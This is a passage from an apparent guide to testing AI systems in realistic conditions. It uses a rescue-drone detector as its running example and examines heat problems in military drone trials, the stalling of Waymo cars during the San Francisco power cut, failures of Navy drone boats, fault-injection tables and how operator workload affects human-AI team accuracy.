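The manufacturer could say that its model marked 90 per cent of the people in the images it processed, and a rescuer could say that the drone found 54 per cent of the people on the slope. The service's claim is about people visible to the camera, so the service should divide the 54 people found by the 72 who were visible. The result is 75 per cent, which is below the 80 per cent the service wants.

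Better cooling would not necessarily let the model mark 90 per cent of everyone the camera saw. The processor may have fallen behind when the wind was shaking the drone, in which case the 12 people it skipped were harder to detect than the rest. If the drone stored its images, the service can run the same compressed model on them later, on a cool processor. If the model marks 9 of the 12, cooling would have raised the rate to 63 out of 72, or 88 per cent. If it marks only 2, the rate would have been 78 per cent, which is still too low.

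The opposite error is to blame the weather for the model's misses. A crew that knows the detector missed someone may decide that the image was too hazy to include in the results. The service should therefore define a "usable" image before the flights, and the people who judge the images should not know what the model marked.

Testers can do some of this work without going into the field, by putting the drone in a heated chamber and feeding it the same recorded images at 20 and 45 degrees Celsius. Any change in the results comes from the hardware. But a chamber has no direct sun, and air moves differently over a drone in flight, so the service still has to fly the drone on hot days.

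### The drone trials at Fort Irwin

In July 2026, the US Army tested new equipment in the heat of California's Mojave Desert during Project Convergence Capstone 6, an experiment at Fort Irwin. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, the military's own account, reports about 10,000 participants and more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations. The Army focused mainly on a new command network that uses AI, but soldiers also flew several models of small drone against a resident opposing force that was free to fight back.

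Officials knew before the exercise that heat could affect the equipment. Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence to stress-test next-gen comms gear in sweltering Mojave Desert* reports that the general in charge mentioned 106 degrees Fahrenheit (41 Celsius) shortly before the start, and that another official expected to learn where equipment needed better housing or cooling. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* cites a peak of 50.5 Celsius and says that lithium-ion batteries struggled.

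The fullest account of the drones is DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, based on four days at the site. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett flew the Bolt-M, an attack drone from the American company Anduril. He found that it overheated if it hovered too long in search of targets, so he had to keep it moving. Anduril staff had given the soldiers a crib sheet for dealing with overheating. Senior officers described soldiers laying T-shirts chilled in ice over hot hardware. Another drone, the water-cooled Perimeter 8, worked by day and by night, which suggests that the problem was how particular machines shed heat. Heat also caused trouble outside the desert. Briefly's *US Army soldiers put drones to the test in the Pacific* quotes a senior soldier from another division as saying that drones tested elsewhere "did not last" in Hawaii's heat and salty air.

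Anduril lists the Bolt-M's range at more than 12 miles (19 kilometres). Bennett had flown it less than half that far, but this doesn't show that the desert reduced its range, because the soldiers gave other reasons for short flights. They shared the airspace with the rest of their division and had only brief slots, so they chose to make more flights over shorter distances. Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal, adds that soldiers used at most half of their drones' endurance to save batteries and avoid losing the aircraft.

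Statisticians call a flight that someone ends early a *censored* observation. It shows that the drone can fly at least that far, but not how much farther it could have gone. Averaging such flights as if each had reached the drone's limit would underestimate the range. A flight that ends because the drone overheats does show a limit in those conditions. To test the advertised figure, the Army would have to clear the airspace, record the temperature and wind, and fly the drone until the battery reached its reserve or the hardware failed.

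Wind and terrain also restricted the flights. The soldiers had trained on the Colorado plains, but at Fort Irwin higher ridges came between the drones and their antennas. When a scout team lost its connection, someone might have to carry the antenna uphill, where the enemy might see them. A member of the team said they had had no crashes since they started using the tripod-mounted antenna. Dust settled on everything, and a soldier had to wipe it off a drone's lens before a two-minute demonstration flight.

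Battery weight was also a problem. On the first day, one scout team tried to carry 11 batteries for a single drone to an observation post and arrived exhausted, so they settled on two. A test with all 11 charged batteries at hand would have overstated how long that team could keep a drone in the air, even if every battery performed to specification.

The division kept manufacturers out of the training area so that its soldiers would fight without their help. This made the trial more realistic but left nobody on hand who could quickly tell a faulty drone from an operator's mistake. A corporal reported that the Rogue 1, made by Teledyne FLIR, took up to ten minutes to assemble and take down and had a 30-second delay. The company's spokesman called the delay "suspect", questioned what had gone wrong with the set-up, and said he had been told there was very little time to train the operators.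 Both accounts could be true. A time-stamped record from the drone would show whether the delay occurred, and a second set of flights by trained operators would show whether training removed it.

Anduril acknowledged that the Bolt-M had overheated and said it was speeding up changes to procedures, software and cooling. Bennett had also wanted better optics to assess targets. Anduril answered that the best sensors are often heavy or expensive, which matters for a drone that destroys itself when it attacks. Neros, whose Archer drone the scouts flew, did not respond to DefenseScoop.

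The trials produced very little evidence about AI. Some of the drones could track a target automatically or fly home if they lost contact, but the soldiers identified targets by looking at the video. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, also drawing on the Wall Street Journal, says that the soldiers did not make full use of the drones' autonomous functions or AI tools, so the trials could not show how well the unused functions work. The faults that soldiers described were mostly in cooling, batteries and radio links, and a better recognition model would not have fixed any of them.

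They still matter to anyone who plans to put a model on such a drone, because the model would draw on the same battery and add heat. Servers overheated too, according to Minval Politika, and an AI tool that runs on a server stops when the server does. The published accounts don't give the number of flights attempted or the number cut short by heat, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. They also describe successes. In one, a platoon leader with only one armoured vehicle left used a drone to destroy enemy vehicles in the simulated battle without exposing his team.

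The Army's test command collected soldiers' comments on the command network and matched them with the systems' digital records so that it could trace a complaint about a faulty application to its cause. It had no results to share when DefenseScoop asked, but the Army may be able to report more later.

### The counter-drone trials at Yuma

Two months later, US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, tested counter-drone equipment in a month of trials called Falcon Peak 26.2 at Yuma Proving Ground in the Arizona desert. Defense Daily's *DoD Begins Falcon Peak Counter-Drone Experiment With Focus On Southern Border* says the trials were due to end on 25 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*, reports from the site that companies brought interceptor drones, shotgun-based weapons and sensors, all of which had to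 feed their data into the same command software. At least 20 companies took part, with between 15 and 30 opportunities to intercept a drone.

The organisers chose Yuma because it resembles much of the border with Mexico, where smugglers fly small commercial drones. *US Army tests counter-drone tech at Mexican border as cartel drone* (Blake, 2026) reports that officials called the border a good place to see how equipment performs outside a laboratory, but said the cartels' drones are not comparable to those used in Ukraine. A good result at Yuma would therefore support a claim about simple drones over a desert.

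Some counter-drone systems failed in US Army tests in Arizona, according to Vedomosti's *Часть противодроновых систем не сработала на испытаниях армии США в Аризоне*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. One drone could not take off because of the heat. An interceptor from Harmattan AI hit its target without destroying it, and a second one brought its target down in under two minutes. The Bumblebee, an interceptor from Perennial Autonomy, only clipped its target. After the company adjusted the software, the Bumblebee destroyed the target on its next outing.

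These failures occurred at different links. The drone that stayed on the ground provided no evidence about its guidance. Harmattan's interceptor reached its target, so its guidance probably worked and the impact was too weak or in the wrong place. Of the three failures, the Bumblebee's miss is the most likely to have been a software fault, because the drone succeeded after a software change, but the second flight may also have had an easier target or less wind. Alternating the old and new software against the same kind of target would separate these explanations. A single success is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

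Roaten, in *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor*, reports that the second version of the Bumblebee had already undergone nine weeks of evaluation in 2026 by early July. Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* says that software to let it find and strike small drones by itself was making progress that month but was not ready for production. It is unclear whether that software or a human pilot was guiding the Bumblebee when it clipped its target at Yuma. Until that is known, the miss should not count against the AI.

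The number of trials also limits what the results can show. If each company had 15 chances, one that succeeded every time could claim a success rate of at least 82 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, or 90 per cent with 30 chances. This holds only if the trials were independent and the software didn't change between them. Emery (2026), in *Operation Falcon Peak 26.2 concludes testing at YPG*, also gives figures from border operations, including 378 detections and 12 engagements in a month. These can't substitute for more trials, because nobody knows how many drones crossed undetected.

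### Maven in snow and eye screening in Thailand

Older cases show the same difficulty with AI that people did use. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's accuracy was 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that it fell below 30 per cent in snow. Snow may have hidden the outlines of vehicles too well for anyone to identify them, or the model may have had too few snowy images to learn from. The analysts' score on the same snowy images would help to show which, because a high score would mean that the images contained the information and the model failed to use it. The Pentagon has since expanded Maven, and in 2025 it raised the ceiling of the main contract to nearly $1.3 billion. The software has also changed, so the 2024 figure describes an old version, but the larger contract is not evidence that the new version works well in snow.

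Google developed a model that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) examined its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses submitted 1,838 images in the first six months, and the system rejected 21 per cent of them as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly. In a bright room the pupil stays small, so less light reaches the retina and the photograph comes out dim. The clinics had to send patients whose images were rejected to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day's work.

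Rejecting a bad image is safer than guessing, but it makes the accuracy figure harder to interpret. If a model graded 79 per cent of images and was right about 95 per cent of those, it would give a correct answer for three quarters of all the images. An evaluator should report both percentages, because a developer can raise the accuracy on graded images by having the model reject more images.

Despite its poor start, the system did well in a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022, *The Lancet Digital Health*). It caught 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for the specialists who reviewed the images, with about the same rate of false alarms. Ungradable images were still one reason for sending patients to a specialist.

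### Artificial corruption and real weather

Waiting for snow or fog is slow, so researchers often add them to existing images by computer. The best-known collection, *ImageNet-C* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), contains ordinary photographs altered with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, motion blur and sensor noise, each at five levels of severity. The correct answers stay the same, and testers can compare each image with its clean original, so any drop in accuracy comes from the corruption.

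*ImageNet-C* only loosely resembles real weather. Its fog is a random pattern laid over the whole picture, regardless of distance. More careful simulations fade each pixel according to its distance, using the formula given earlier. Even these miss other changes that come with real fog, such as droplets on the lens, wet ground that reflects light, and people wearing different clothes. *ACDC* (Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) is a better check for driving. It has about 4,000 real street images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness, each paired with a view of the same place in good conditions.

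Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions a Reliable Proxy for Real-World Corruptions?*, compared how models that label every pixel of a street scene (as road, car, person and so on) perform under artificial image corruption and in real bad weather. Models that did better on average under artificial corruption also tended to do better in real bad weather, though the strength of the relationship depended on the kind of corruption. This supports using artificially corrupted images to choose between models. But as with accuracy estimates from unlabelled images, a correct ranking doesn't show that even the best model is good enough.

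The rescue service can measure how closely its artificial fog matches real fog. It films 50 volunteers on a clear day and again in fog, in the same positions, then adds artificial fog to the clear images at the visibility it measured in the real fog. Suppose the detector misses 12 people in the artificial fog and 20 in the real fog, including 11 people it misses in both. A miss in artificial fog is then a strong warning, since 11 of those 12 people were also missed in real fog. Detections are less reliable evidence, because the detector found 38 people in artificial fog but missed 9 of them, almost a quarter, in real fog. On those figures, the service could use artificial fog to reject a bad new version of the detector overnight, but it would still have to fly a promising one in real fog before sending it on a search.

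## Testing lost communications, missing data and failed supporting systems

A detector that works in real fog helps the crew only if its marks reach them with the correct positions. This requires a radio link, a positioning signal, a map and power. The rescue service has only flown with a working link, good positioning and current maps, so it has to deliberately take these away in tests to learn what happens without them.

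### Drawing a dependency map

A *dependency map* is a diagram with an arrow from each thing a system needs to the part that needs it. It is easiest to draw backwards from the result the service wants, which is a ground team walking to the right spot. The team needs a position from the crew. To give one, the crew needs a mark on its screen, a map and a way to talk to the team. The mark reaches the screen through a relay on the ridge, which needs mains power. The service can stop tracing at anything it can neither change nor replace, such as the positioning satellites.

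Suppose the service now also rents a larger cloud detector, which runs on a distant company's servers. It checks the drone's images whenever the link works, and the compressed detector on the drone takes over when the link fails. A specialist in another town confirms doubtful marks. Both additions probably help when conditions are good, but they also make the system depend on an internet connection, a login service and the specialist.

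The dependency map is most useful for finding shared causes of failure. The relay, the mobile phone mast and the router at the base may all draw power from one substation, which a plain list of equipment would not show. People who draw the map from memory will miss some arrows, so the service should also switch off the mains at the base during an exercise and see what stops. It might find that the map software won't start without contacting a licence server, even though the maps are stored on the laptop.

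### Removing, delaying and corrupting each dependency

A dependency can vanish, arrive late or arrive wrong, and the service can stage each of these.

| Dependency | Remove | Delay | Corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at the base | Switch off the mains | Start the generator ten minutes late | Dip the voltage so that the router restarts |
| Network | Turn off the relay | Hold every message for ten seconds | Damage some of the images |
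| Positioning | Disconnect the receiver | Send positions five seconds old | Shift every position by 200 metres |
| Maps | Delete the map file | Load last year's map | Misplace one path |
| Search database | Block access | Show an hour-old list of searched areas | Mark an unsearched gully as searched |
| Cloud model | Block the server | Return answers after 30 seconds | Return answers for the wrong image |
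| Remote specialist | Nobody answers | Answer after ten minutes | Confirm a false mark |

A crew will usually notice when something disappears, but late or wrong data can look normal on the screen. If the vehicle locating a casualty is moving at 10 metres a second, a five-second-old reading of its own position puts the casualty 50 metres from where they are lying.

The size of the fault matters too. Software often waits a fixed time for a reply before switching to a fallback. If that limit is 30 seconds, a server that answers after 29 may do more harm than one that doesn't answer at all, because the drone never switches over. The service should therefore test several delays, including some just below the limit.

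So should it try several patterns of loss. Suppose a link loses a tenth of the images. If the losses are scattered at random, a person who is in view for five seconds will almost certainly appear in some image that gets through. If they come as one six-second gap every minute, that person can fall entirely inside the gap. Drones that fly behind ridges tend to suffer gaps, so the service should record the pattern on real flights and reproduce it on the bench, with a program that holds back or discards messages between the drone's software and the crew's screen. (An opponent who jams the link would choose the worst moment, which calls for different tests.)

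The table contains 21 single faults and 189 pairs of faults in different dependencies. A pairwise set like the one for weather and light could include all those pairs in a few dozen bench runs, but one fault can mask another. If the drone lands as soon as it loses positioning, the same run can't show the effect of a slow cloud server. The service has to check that both faults took effect before it counts a pair as covered. It should also add larger groups based on the dependency map, such as the relay, mast and router failing together.

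### What to measure besides accuracy

Suppose the relay fails 10 minutes into a search. At 12 minutes the drone marks a person. At 14 minutes the crew realises that the picture has frozen, and at 22 minutes the link returns. The drone then sends what it has stored, and by 25 minutes the crew has seen all of it. The *time to notice* was 4 minutes. The *time to recover* was 15 minutes, because it runs until the crew has caught up. The *delay* on the mark was between 10 and 13 minutes.

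Average delay can be misleading if the service calculates it only from messages that arrived. The *age of data* avoids this problem because it keeps rising throughout an outage. It is the current time minus the time at which the drone captured the newest image on the crew's screen. Just before the link returned, the age was 12 minutes, long enough for a lost walker moving at 4 kilometres an hour to travel 800 metres.

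The service also needs to know how good the fallback is. Suppose the cloud detector marks 90 per cent of visible people and the compressed one 75 per cent, but the drone marks nobody while it waits for a server it can no longer reach. The link is down for 20 per cent of the search, and the drone spends a quarter of that time waiting. If people come into view at a steady rate, the overall result is

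$$0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.75 + 0.05 \times 0 \approx 0.83.$$

That is above the service's target of 80 per cent. But the service claims at least 80 per cent whether the link is working or lost, and while the link is lost the rate is only $0.1125/0.20$, or 56 per cent. Switching over instantly would raise this to 75 per cent, which is still too low, so the service would need a better detector on the drone as well as a faster switch.

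### Three services at 95 per cent

Suppose the crew needs the mobile network, the map server and the login service, and each is available 95 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three are up

$$0.95^3 = 0.857$$

of the time. For about one hour in seven, the crew lacks at least one of them.

The three services do not fail independently if they all draw power from the same substation. Suppose power cuts take out all three together for 3 per cent of the time, and unrelated faults account for the rest of each service's 5 per cent. All three are then up 91 per cent of the time, a little more than the independent calculation gives. The chance that all three are down together rises far more, from $0.05^3$, or 0.0125 per cent, if they are independent to 3 per cent with the shared supply.

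Whether services fail independently matters most for backups. If the three services were alternative ways of reaching a ground team, a calculation that assumes independent failures would predict about an hour a year with no contact, when the true figure would be about 11 days.

An average over the year can also hide when failures occur. Suppose storms take up 10 per cent of the hours, and the mobile network is down for half of that time and at no other time. The network is still available 95 per cent of the time, but if 40 per cent of searches take place in storms, about one search in five will have no mobile network. Availability needs to be reweighted by operational profile, as the detector's results were.

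### The local model as a different test article

The compressed detector on the drone is a different test article from the larger one in the cloud, even if the supplier made it from the larger one. Common ways to compress a model, all of which can change its output, are to store its numbers with fewer bits (*quantisation*), to delete connections that seem to matter little (*pruning*), or to train a smaller model to imitate it.

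How much accuracy a model loses to quantisation depends heavily on the number of bits, the method, the model and the task. In *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?*, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared five language models with their quantised versions on long documents and long answers. Storing the numbers in 8 bits reduced accuracy by about 0.8 per cent on average, but some 4-bit versions lost up to 59 per cent on tasks with long inputs. One 4-bit method hardly affected a Qwen model but reduced the accuracy of a Llama model of similar size by 32 per cent on the same task. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found almost no loss on reasoning problems when only a model's weights were reduced to 4 bits. A supplier's assurance that "4-bit is fine" may therefore be true of one model and task and badly wrong about another.

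Two models with similar overall scores can still give different answers. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) found that compressed language models with nearly unchanged accuracy had switched many answers from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. Suppose a large detector and its compressed version are tested on images of 100 people. Both find 80, only the large one finds another 10, only the compressed one finds another 8, and both miss 2. Their detection rates are 90 and 88 per cent, yet they disagree about 18 people. If most of the 10 people found only by the large detector were lying under trees, the compressed one is much worse for a forest search than the two-point gap suggests.

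Earlier research gives some reason to expect that pattern. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker and colleagues, 2019) found that pruning an image model reduced accuracy most on unusual and noisy images but barely changed average accuracy. The study is old and didn't use aerial images, but its finding is relevant because a drone is likely to lose its link in the same gullies where people are hard to see.

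The service should therefore run both detectors on the same field images and look at the people they disagree about. It should also test the switch from one detector to the other, because a confidence score of 0.7 may mean something different from each, and a threshold that suits one can give the crew too many false marks from the other. With a language model, the local version may also take over halfway through a job without the notes or documents the cloud model was using.

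### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it may proceed, and remains stopped until it receives an answer.

The best record of that day is Waymo's (2026) account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its service. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 pm Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

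Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. Tests could easily have missed the problem. Suppose ten employees can each answer one request a minute. They keep up with eight requests a minute, but at 14 a minute the queue grows by four every minute. After a quarter of an hour, 60 cars are waiting and the next one will wait six minutes. Sending a single car to a dark signal would never reveal this, however often the test was repeated, because the delay arose when the power cut made many cars send requests to the same small staff at once.

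Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts that fleet at more than 2,500 cars. Together, these figures imply at least 35 cars for each person on duty.

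How badly the cars did depends on the measure. Waymo's filing reports 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, over 96 per cent of which ended with the car driving on by itself. One car could account for several stops, and Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of them. But the total counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one, and the filing doesn't give their lengths. CBS News cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. That is under 1 per cent of 7,000 crossings, and a 99 per cent success rate per crossing would look excellent in a test report, though people surely didn't report every case.

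The rate per crossing leaves out what a stopped car blocks. At 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to messages that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reprinted. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports a city supervisor's claim that stalled cars also hindered emergency vehicles on their way to the failed substation. If so, the cars were delaying repairs to the substation they depended on. Some cars also blocked other Waymo cars. A post at Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and the internet, observes that staff who help each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because the cars may have to move in a particular order.

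Recovery also depended on people. The city's emergency chief testified that police had to help clear cars from at least four intersections and that one caller spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo knew of only two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand. The company has accepted responsibility for officials' difficulty reaching it.

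Accounts differ on whether a mobile network failure also contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut took down cellular networks as well as traffic signals, and CBS News says that the cars lost contact with their base. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and doesn't mention a network failure. The cause matters because extra staff would shorten a queue of requests but couldn't help a car without a connection, which needs to be able to pull over by itself. Time-stamped logs of each request and reply would show whether lost connections contributed.

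Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark a blacked-out region so that cars there need to send fewer. The company could replay that evening's requests with both changes in place and see whether the queue still forms. If it doesn't, that would support a claim about power cuts but not about earthquakes, which may also damage roads and phone masts. In the Reuters article that Cyprus Mail republished, Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, says regulators should demand proof that things will go better in an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety agency, wants them to require backup remote operations.

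Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). A holiday crowd may stop cars for reasons unrelated to dark signals, so this doesn't show that the fixes failed.

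### The Navy's drone boats

In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 autonomous boats when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, leaving them dead in the water, according to a Wall Street Journal account excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The boats, which relied on Anduril's Lattice software, became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Personnel worked through the night and were still towing boats ashore at 9 the next morning. In a follow-up report seen by the Journal, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

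The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that over a dozen boats were idled. If each of 30 boats had an independent 5 per cent chance of stopping, the chance of 13 or more stopping would be less than one in a billion, so a shared cause is almost certain. More boats with the same software would not have provided a backup.

Anduril replied that the critical coverage had picked a few setbacks out of thousands of tests a year and left out the context. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company acknowledged that several boats had needed a tow because of a software fault, and said it fixed the fault before testing resumed. It also argued that large exercises are the right place to find such faults because they join systems built on different assumptions. That is a fair defence of holding the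 test, but it doesn't address the sailors' complaint about what Anduril had told them beforehand. The number of successful tests elsewhere is also weak evidence of how 30 boats behave when they receive the same inputs at once.

The public accounts don't explain which inputs the boats rejected or why. If messages were arriving in a form the software wouldn't accept, a test that only cut the link would not have exposed the fault. Rejecting a bad input is often sensible, but here it had the same effect as losing the input.

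Idling is a safe fallback only where nothing will run into the boat. In a separate Navy test off California that July, one drone boat stalled and another struck its side and vaulted over the deck, as Dawn (2025) reported from videos that Reuters had obtained. A test of a fallback therefore has to include other traffic and continue until someone recovers the boats.

### The command network at Capstone 6

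The US Army's exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, where the small drones overheated, mainly tested a prototype called Next Generation Command and Control. The prototype combines radios and other links, computers, a shared store of data, and applications, some of which use AI. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so a soldier using an application may not be able to tell whether a fault lies in the application, the data or the radio.

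DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that soldiers valued live position tracking and some of the AI tools, but said that hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often, and some applications didn't display all the data they needed. Missing data may be the most dangerous of these problems, because an empty patch of map can mean that no enemy is there or that no report has arrived. A tester can check how soldiers interpret such gaps by withholding known reports and asking them what they believe is there. Displaying the age of the newest report for each area would help them answer correctly.

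The network can use private 5G, satellite and ground radio links, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Having three routes protects well against a fault in one of them, but less well against heat that disables a computer they all pass through. The published accounts don't report how often the routes failed together. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* confirms the connection and heat problems, and quotes the division's commander saying the shared picture of the battlefield worked well and helped him move forces faster.

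The Army also used simulation to put the network under load. Borgeson (2026) explains in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* that simulated units sent messages alongside the real ones, and staff could increase the traffic as needed. This tests whether the network can carry a large force's messages, which the soldiers present could not have generated alone. It doesn't test what happens when links drop. The Army is still building its simulation of cut, degraded and intermittent networks, and the officer in charge hopes to have a fuller version by the next experiment. The delay is reasonable because his team has to make sure the models don't interfere with one another.

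The exercise produced real connection failures, but the testers did not control them. They could learn that a unit had lost its link and what it did next. To learn how much delay or loss the applications can tolerate, they would have to repeat the same task at several levels of delay and loss, and compare the results with those of a unit using voice radio and a paper map.

Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, argues that US forces should assume they will have poor or no connectivity in most future operations, and should test AI in battlefield conditions that were not part of its training. Defence and AI companies helped fund the report, but heavy jamming in Ukraine makes the assumption reasonable. The Army judged the prototype network "functional but not optimized" and ready for more units, starting with a corps headquarters later this year. Its head of command-and-control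 acquisition told DefenseScoop that it is easier to provide data and applications to higher headquarters than to provide radios and portable computers to lower units. A headquarters probably also has steadier power and better links, so success there would be weak evidence that the network will work for a scout team behind a ridge.

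## Testing with operators under realistic workload

How well people use an AI system depends partly on how much attention they can give it, and a scout behind a ridge has less to spare than an officer at a headquarters. Testers therefore can't infer how well a crew will do with the system from how the system scores by itself.

Suppose the rescue service's detector labels each image "person" or "no person", and a volunteer accepts or overrules the label. The service may know how accurate each is alone and still not know how accurate they will be together. If each mislabels 10 per cent of images and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1 per cent. But people under trees are hard for either to see, so the volunteer might mislabel half of the images that the detector gets wrong, and both would then be wrong about 5 per cent. Seeing the detector's label can also lead the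 volunteer to correct a mistake or make a new one.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

### How acceptance and rejection affect accuracy

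Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $c$ the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and $r$ the share of its correct advice that the operator wrongly rejects. The team's accuracy is

$$A_{\text{team}} = a(1-r) + (1-a)c.$$

This assumes that an operator who overrules a wrong label chooses the right one, as happens when there are only two labels. With more labels, an operator may notice an error and still choose another wrong label.

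Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and the volunteer catches 80 per cent of its errors under a light workload and 30 per cent under a heavy one.

| Load | Errors caught | Correct advice rejected | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 0% | 98% |
| High | 30% | 0% | 93% |
| Low | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| High | 30% | 10% | 84% |

If the volunteer always accepts correct advice, high load lowers the team's accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, which means seven mistakes in every 100 decisions instead of two. Even a low rate of wrongful rejection matters, because most of the advice is correct. At low load, the team becomes less accurate than the AI alone if the volunteer rejects more than 8.9 per cent of correct advice. At high load, the limit is 3.3 per cent.

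The detector may still help most at high load, when volunteers check its output least. Suppose that without it, volunteers are right 95 per cent of the time at low load and 80 per cent at high load. With it, if they never reject a correct output, they gain 3 points at low load and 13 at high load. A trial run only at low load would underestimate the detector's benefit and overestimate how well volunteers catch its errors.

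### Designing the trial

The service should recruit from its ordinary roster, including volunteers who seldom fly, and give them the training that new crews will really get. If that is two hours, a week of coaching would make the trial misleading. (After Capstone 6, one drone maker blamed poor results partly on short training.)

Each crew could take part in four sessions, with and without the detector, at low and high load. At low load, a rested crew watches images from one drone. At high load, the same crew works at four in the morning after a normal working day, and also answers radio calls, records which gullies it has searched and plans battery changes. The images arrive at the pace of a real search and the crew can't pause them. Comparing the two loads measures the combined effect of fatigue, time pressure and competing tasks. To find out which does the most harm, the service would have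 to vary them separately.

In the comparison arm, crews search the images in their usual way, without the detector. Without this arm, the service can't tell whether a crew found someone because of the detector or would have found them anyway. Each session needs different images of similar difficulty, and the service should randomise the order of sessions so that practice doesn't favour one arm.

Natural errors may be too rare to study. If the detector is right 90 per cent of the time, it makes about ten errors in 100 images. A crew that catches three of them has an observed catch rate of 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Testers can therefore plant errors, preferably by replaying mistakes the detector has made. They should do this with recordings or in exercises, never during a real search.

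*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier trial of this kind, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms and 12 of every 40 came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

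Operators who meet many planted errors may become suspicious, catch more errors than they would in ordinary use and reject more correct advice. The service can reduce this effect by spreading a few planted errors over many crews and sessions.

Using many crews also makes the results more precise, because decisions by the same crew are correlated, like trials flown on the same foggy night. If 24 crews each make 40 decisions and the correlation is 0.1, doubling the number of crews doubles the information, but doubling the number of decisions per crew adds only about 10 per cent.

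### What to measure

The service should choose its measures before the trial and report them separately for each level of load.

| Measure | Calculation | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | Correct final decisions out of all decisions | More AI errors in the trial than in the field |
| AI errors caught | Wrong labels that the crew corrected, out of all wrong labels | Planted errors that are too obvious |
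| Correct advice rejected | Correct labels that the crew overruled, out of all correct labels | Crews that expect planted errors |
| Response time | Time from the image's arrival to the decision | Leaving out images that nobody answered |
| Workload rating | The crew's own scores for effort, time pressure and similar demands | Crews that are reluctant to admit they were struggling |

The formula above corrects for planted errors. If 30 per cent of the trial's labels are wrong and the crew catches 30 per cent of those errors, it will be right 79 per cent of the time. At the detector's normal error rate of 10 per cent, the same crew would be right 93 per cent of the time, provided it catches the same share of errors when they are rarer.

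NASA's Task Load Index is a standard workload questionnaire that covers six aspects of workload, including mental demand and frustration. The service should also check how the crew did on its other tasks, because a crew can keep its accuracy high on the task being tested by ignoring the radio.

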